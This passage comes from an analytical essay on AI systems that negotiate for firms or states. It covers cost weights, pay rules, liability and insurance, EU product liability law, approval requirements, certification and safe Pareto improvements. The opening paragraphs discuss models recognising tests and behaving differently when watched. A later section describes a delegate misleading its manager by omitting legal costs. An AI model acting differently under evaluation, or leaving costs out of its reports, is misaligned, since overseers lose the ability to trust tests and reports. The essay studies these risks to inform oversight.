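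A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

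Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because the consequences aren't real. In the payer test, it might accept low offers to seem considerate, or fight freely because the neighbouring country doesn't exist. If this affected all three versions equally, it would cancel out when the tester compared them. But the version with an innocent third party looks more like an ethics test than the others, so the effect may be stronger there. The tester can ask the model how artificial the records from each version look, and rewrite the prompts until all three look equally artificial.

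A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough. When models do mention it, the results can become unusable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can weaken the signals associated with test awareness and see whether the model's choices change. If a model is available only through a company's interface, nobody outside the company can fully rule out that test awareness affected its choices.

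### Is the delegate only obeying?

A delegate told to win the largest possible share for A is following its instructions when it refuses 55. Liang and Xu describe the prompt as the contract between a firm and its bargaining agent, and the prompt here leaves out the cost of war. A low cost weight would then come from the instruction, and a different model given the same prompt might behave the same way.

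The tester can check this by changing the instruction. One prompt could ask for the largest share, another for the best result for A after all costs, and a third could add that the delegate should avoid harming outsiders. If A bears the costs of war and the delegate's weight rises from 0 to 1 when the second prompt replaces the first, the instruction was the problem. If the weight stays at 0 under the second prompt, the delegate is departing from what A asked for, and the resulting war would be an unendorsed conflict.

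Scores for loyalty to the user aren't enough to tell unpaid costs from miscoordination and malice. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that negotiate for individual users, counts a negotiation as a faithful success only if the agent reaches a deal within the user's limits when one exists, and reaches none when it doesn't. An agent that refused an offer of 55 would succeed if its user's minimum was 60 but fail if it was 50, even though a third party would lose the same amount in both cases.

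Some of this ambiguity will remain whatever the tester does. If the instructions don't mention the neighbouring country, a weight of 0 could mean that the delegate is indifferent to the neighbour's losses, or that it believes A would want it to ignore them. Asking the delegate why may only produce a justification after the fact. Removing the instructions doesn't help, since a model trained to be helpful will infer what someone wants from almost any prompt. The test can therefore measure a delegate's cost weight only under a particular instruction, not the weight it would give to costs if nobody had asked it for anything.

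## What would make a delegate take the costs into account?

The supplier's AI system rejected an offer of 55,000 dollars because its score left out 10,000 in legal costs. If the supplier subtracts those costs from the score, a trial is worth 50,000 to the system, and it accepts the offer. But if the subcontractors pay the legal costs, the supplier has no reason to subtract them, and someone outside the firm has to give it a reason. A supplier that chose a stubborn system to get better offers won't want to correct it.

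### Changing the delegate's reward

An AI system has no money, so charging it for a conflict means changing what its developer rewards in training or what its principal asks for in the prompt. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) note that a principal who tries this must either understand what motivates the system or assume that it responds to the same incentives as people. The earlier test, which varies the charge on a delegate's score, can show whether the system responds to the charge at all.

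Some costs arrive after the supplier has scored the system. In one version of the lawsuit, the buyer took its business elsewhere after the trial, which cost the supplier another 15,000 over two years. The supplier could wait two years before scoring the system, but by then the system would have handled many other disputes. Subtracting an estimate of this loss on the day of the verdict is more practical. If the estimate is 12,000, the system values a trial at 38,000 instead of the true 35,000, so it wrongly refuses only offers between those two figures. Without an estimate, it wrongly refuses all offers between 35,000 and 50,000. The supplier can correct the estimate as it learns how many buyers leave.

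A pass mark needs a different correction. In the earlier example, a delegate kept its post only if its principal ended up with at least 50. The other side offered 40, and fighting gave a 30 per cent chance of 60 and a 70 per cent chance of 10. Suppose keeping the post is worth 1 to the delegate.

| Pay rule | Value of settling for 40 | Value of fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for keeping the post, 0 for losing it | 0 | 0.3 | Fight |
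| 1 for keeping the post, −9 for losing it | −9 | −6 | Fight |
| 1 for each unit the principal ends up with | 40 | 25 | Settle |

The harsher penalty doesn't change the delegate's choice. It widens the advantage of fighting from 0.3 to 3, because a delegate that settles is certain to be penalised, while one that fights has a 30 per cent chance of escaping the penalty. A penalty can discourage the gamble only if it is larger for ending up with 10 than with 40. Paying the delegate in proportion to the outcome has this effect.

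The principal can still offer the delegate a bonus for reaching 50 if it is small enough. With one point per unit and a bonus of V, settling is worth 40 to the delegate and fighting is worth 25 + 0.3V, so the delegate settles if V is below 50. Voters find it harder to grade a leader this way because, as Downs and Rocke argue, they can't tell a bad decision from bad luck. The developer of an AI system, however, can replay the same dispute thousands of times and reward the choice that does best on average.

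Proportional pay doesn't help if the delegate's own losses are capped. In the dispute where each side held 50 and had an even chance of winning a war, A's delegate could lose only its budget of 10, so it refused any settlement below 65. With a budget of 60, it would bear the whole loss from defeat. War would then be worth 40 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = −10 to it, and it would accept any settlement above 40, as A would. If the budget is just a number in a training program, it is easy to raise.

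These corrections weaken the principal's bargaining position. The delegate with proportional pay accepts anything above 25, so an opponent that knows this has no reason to offer 40. If the opponent makes one final offer, it can offer just over 25 and keep nearly all of the gain from peace. The principal is still slightly better off than in a war, but it may prefer a tougher delegate, especially if other people would bear the losses from fighting.

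### Liability, insurance and deposits

Liability can make the principal bear a third party's losses. Suppose the subcontractors pay the supplier's 10,000 in legal costs, but the law requires the supplier to reimburse them. A trial is then worth 50,000 to the supplier instead of 60,000. A faithful system that knows the rule will accept 55,000 rather than go to trial.

Liability does not correct a system that ignores its own principal's costs, because the system will ignore the cost of compensation too. The case still goes to trial, and the supplier pays the compensation. That payment may prompt the supplier's managers to look for the fault, but they already had a reason to look if the supplier was paying its own legal bills.

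Gabison and Xian describe several ways US law can make a principal pay for harm its agent causes. A principal may be liable for negligent selection if it chose the agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent properly. Under vicarious liability, a principal is liable for what the agent does within the job, even if the principal was careful. Vicarious liability generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and courts look at how much control the principal exercised to decide whether an agent is one. If they applied the same test to AI systems, a firm might escape vicarious liability by exercising little control over its system, but it would then be more exposed to a claim of negligent supervision.

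All of these rules apply only when someone has committed a legal wrong. Filing a lawsuit is lawful, and the subcontractors signed contracts that let the supplier pass on its costs, so they would probably have no claim.

Liability also deters less when the principal can't pay for the whole loss. Suppose the supplier expects to gain 60,000 dollars from a trial. The trial costs it nothing but has a 5 per cent chance of ruining a subcontractor, which would lose 1 million. The subcontractor's expected loss is therefore 50,000. If the supplier had to cover any loss in full, a trial would be worth only 10,000 to it, and it would accept a settlement of 55,000. But if the supplier has just 80,000 to pay with, its expected liability is only 4,000. A trial is then worth 56,000, so it refuses the settlement.

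The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The supplier can't pay even a tenth of the original million, so doubling the damages would change nothing. Because the supplier has limited liability, a delegate that serves it faithfully will gamble with the subcontractor's money.

Compulsory insurance would ensure the subcontractor gets its million, but whether it prevents the trial depends on how the insurer charges. If the insurer charges 50,000 for every trial, the supplier will settle. If it charges a fixed yearly premium, the supplier pays the same whether or not it sues. A trial is then worth the full 60,000, and the supplier is keener to fight than it was without insurance, when it risked its own 80,000. To set the right price, the insurer has to know how the delegate behaves. It has good reason to test the delegate before covering it, because it would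 have to pay the million.

A government could instead require a deposit that the firm forfeits if its delegate causes harm. In this example, the supplier settles once it has more than 100,000 at stake, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 100,000 cancels out the 5,000 by which a trial beats the offer. A deposit can therefore change the decision even if it covers only a tenth of the possible damage, but the subcontractor would still be short by 900,000 if the full damage occurred. A supplier with 80,000 could not afford the deposit, and the rule would also exclude small firms with careful delegates.

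### What the EU's new rules leave out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the directive also makes defects easier to prove and requires companies to disclose more evidence. Both changes matter to an injured person who can't inspect the software.

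Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. AI systems already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

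The directive would do little about most of the conflicts discussed here. It covers injury (including psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. Property used both privately and professionally is included, as Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) points out, but purely professional property is not. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for financial loss alone. The subcontractors are companies that lost only money, so they would get nothing. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim either.

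The directive also makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, not the firm that uses the system. Yet a negotiating system may work as its manufacturer intended and still harm outsiders because its user told it to win as much as possible. Claims against the user depend mainly on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

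### Approval before a fight

A firm can let its AI system settle freely but require a manager's approval before it sues. The manager compares the offer of 55,000 with the 50,000 a trial is worth and accepts the offer. Requiring approval works whether the system ignores legal costs, has a pass mark or can't do the arithmetic. It does not help the subcontractors, because a manager whose firm pays nothing for the trial will approve it.

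Approval takes time, and the other side's final offer may expire before it comes. There may also be too many cases to review. A manager who needs 15 minutes for each case can review 32 in an eight-hour day. If the system proposes 50 lawsuits a day, 18 must wait or go through unread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that human oversight of interacting agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, has similar doubts about monitoring agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

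A firm can limit how many of a delegate's actions people must review by requiring approval only for expensive or irreversible steps. A lawsuit would need approval, but a week's delay in a negotiation probably wouldn't, even if thousands of such delays together cost more than the lawsuit.

The manager also depends on accurate information. If the system reports only that a court would award 60,000 on average and the buyer has offered 55,000, the manager will approve the trial. Gabison and Xian list deception and manipulation among the behaviours that can undermine oversight, but here the system only has to leave out the legal costs. The manager should therefore get that figure from another source, such as the firm's accounts.

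An approval rule also weakens the supplier's bargaining position. A buyer facing an openly stubborn system would offer 60,000, as in the earlier example of strategic delegation. If the buyer knows that a manager must approve any lawsuit, it can offer 50,000 and expect the manager to accept. The case settles either way, but the rule costs the supplier 10,000.

Requiring approval for settlements has the opposite effect. Schelling's board of directors gained bargaining power because its representative could not agree to a higher price without a meeting. A firm that worries mainly about overpaying may choose this kind of rule, even though it does not protect the firm from needless fights.

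### Certification and outside monitoring

A firm's own controls apply only within the firm, as Reid and colleagues emphasise, so the supplier can't require the buyer's managers to approve anything. Both sides could instead agree to use only delegates that an outside body has certified.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose this kind of arrangement for AI agents that operate people's accounts on digital platforms. If a platform can block any agent it likes, developers and users have less reason to invest in useful ones. If users can send in any agent they like, some of the harm those agents cause falls on the platform and on other people, so developers have too little reason to prevent it. Under Zhang and Xu's compromise, the platform must admit agents certified to meet certain requirements, such as keeping auditable records, staying within the user's authorisation and letting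 the user withdraw it. The platform may refuse the rest. The compromise wastes less value than either extreme in simulations, but Zhang and Xu present the simulations only as illustrations of the model.

An arbitration service could apply the same idea to disputes by admitting only delegates that pass a test of how they weigh conflict costs. Unlike approval by a manager, the test could include costs that fall on third parties. It would have to cover the delegate's prompt as well as its model, and any other system to which it passes work, because a certified delegate that counts legal costs could hand the bargaining to one that doesn't. In the model in *Post-AGI Economies*, the gap between the principal's welfare and the objective of the last delegate in a chain is the sum of the gaps at each step.

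Requiring that users can withdraw authorisation also makes a delegate easy to replace, so the supplier gains less by choosing a stubborn one. The supplier may dislike certification for that reason.

States already accept outside monitoring of their own delegates, according to *War is Governance*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review* about why enemies obey laws of war. Fighting a war creates conflicts of interest between a country's citizens and its elected officials, between those officials and commanders, and along the chain of command. A government struggles to control its forces in the field, so it benefits from international rules that help outsiders monitor and discipline them. It therefore has a reason to accept the rules even if it isn't sure the enemy will follow them.

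To protect itself, a principal may want outside monitoring of its AI delegate, and that monitoring can also protect third parties, as the laws of war protect civilians. But *War is Governance* also concludes that these laws help states build huge armies by making them easier to control. Reliable auditors could similarly lead firms to hand many more disputes to AI systems, so the total harm might rise even if each system caused less.

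The laws of war mostly govern how soldiers fight, but the problem here is a delegate that chooses to fight when it could settle. Outside inspectors can find a bombed hospital, but they may never learn of a reasonable offer that a delegate refused in private. Auditors of AI delegates would therefore need records of the offers as well as the harm.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

The remedies so far try to make fighting less attractive to the delegate. Principals can also leave the delegates as stubborn as they are and make their failures to agree less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to do this with a safe Pareto improvement, a joint change to the delegates' instructions that gives every principal at least as much as before, however the delegates would have played.

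In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each has a delegate who either demands it or gives way. By default, each country sends an army, so if both delegates demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell both delegates to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were still a war. The table gives the first country's figure and then the second's.

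| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Delegates' scores without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' scores are the same as the payoffs in the original game, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Neither country has to know how likely war was. For example, if each delegate would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have followed one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

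The two firms in the lawsuit could do something similar by replacing the trial with an arbitrator who gives the supplier the same 60 per cent chance but costs each firm only 1,000. If the systems counted that lower cost, the bargaining range would shrink from 20,000 to 2,000, and the systems might reach agreement less often. The firms should therefore have each system score arbitration as it would have scored a trial. This also works if the supplier's system ignores legal costs. That system would still refuse an offer of 55,000, but the refusal would cost each firm 1,000 instead of 10,000. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, the principals' preferences determine what counts as an improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) observes that these preferences typically aren't related to the goals the delegates act on.

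The method works only if the new instructions are public and binding, and each side's instructions apply only if the other side adopts them too. Without that last condition, a country in the desert example that left its army at home could be invaded, getting −5 while the invader got 5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check. If a side promises to give up certain actions, for example, the other side can see afterwards whether it broke the promise.

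Oesterheld and Conitzer also make two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that a delegate never chooses an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect its other choices. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Without the second assumption, a country could lose from the change. For example, if the first country's delegate took the harmless clash less seriously and demanded the desert more often, the second country might get 0 where it would have got 1.

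Language models may well violate this assumption. In Masumori and Ikegami's small experiment, GPT-4o attacked much less often when the prompt described the situation as a game. A model may also have trouble treating a clash as a war when it has information that the clash is harmless.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could count a cost they were told to count when responding to threats, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent gives up a market. Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about a threat by Alice to burn 100 dollars. Alice can then make that threat instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. The agent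 has to count a cost that Bob doesn't bear, which is the reverse of a delegate ignoring a cost that its principal does bear.

Across 101 scenarios, simply telling a model to adopt this goal worked poorly. Extra training and a three-step procedure both brought its responses to the harmless threats much closer to its responses to ordinary ones. In the procedure, the model identifies a harmless threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, without knowing that the original was harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. But Alice will change her threat only if she believes that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, and the experiments didn't test whether she would believe this.

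If several improvements are possible, the principals may disagree about which to adopt. In a variant of the desert example, one improvement avoids war by letting the first country take the desert whenever both demand it, but the second country prefers a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, because it will usually still gain from avoiding war.

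Side payments make safe improvements possible in more disputes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments substantially increased both how often an improvement existed and how much the players gained. Payments also made it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players could argue about how to divide the gain. Random games may not resemble real disputes, so these results don't show how often two firms or states could use the method.

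Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a bet to an outsider. In their game of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two players a total of 6. The players agree that if their choices would have led to a crash, they will avoid it and pay the outsider the 24 that this saves. This leaves them with the same payoffs as a crash would, so they have no reason to play differently. An outsider who expects a crash one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a point for the bet, and the players keep that money whatever happens. The outsider must have no way to influence the players' choices, because the outsider is paid only when those choices would have led to a crash.

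None of these methods protects third parties, because a change counts as an improvement if it benefits the principals, even if it harms others. If the supplier and the buyer agreed to replace the trial with a month in which both stopped paying their subcontractors, that would count as an improvement as long as both firms came out ahead.
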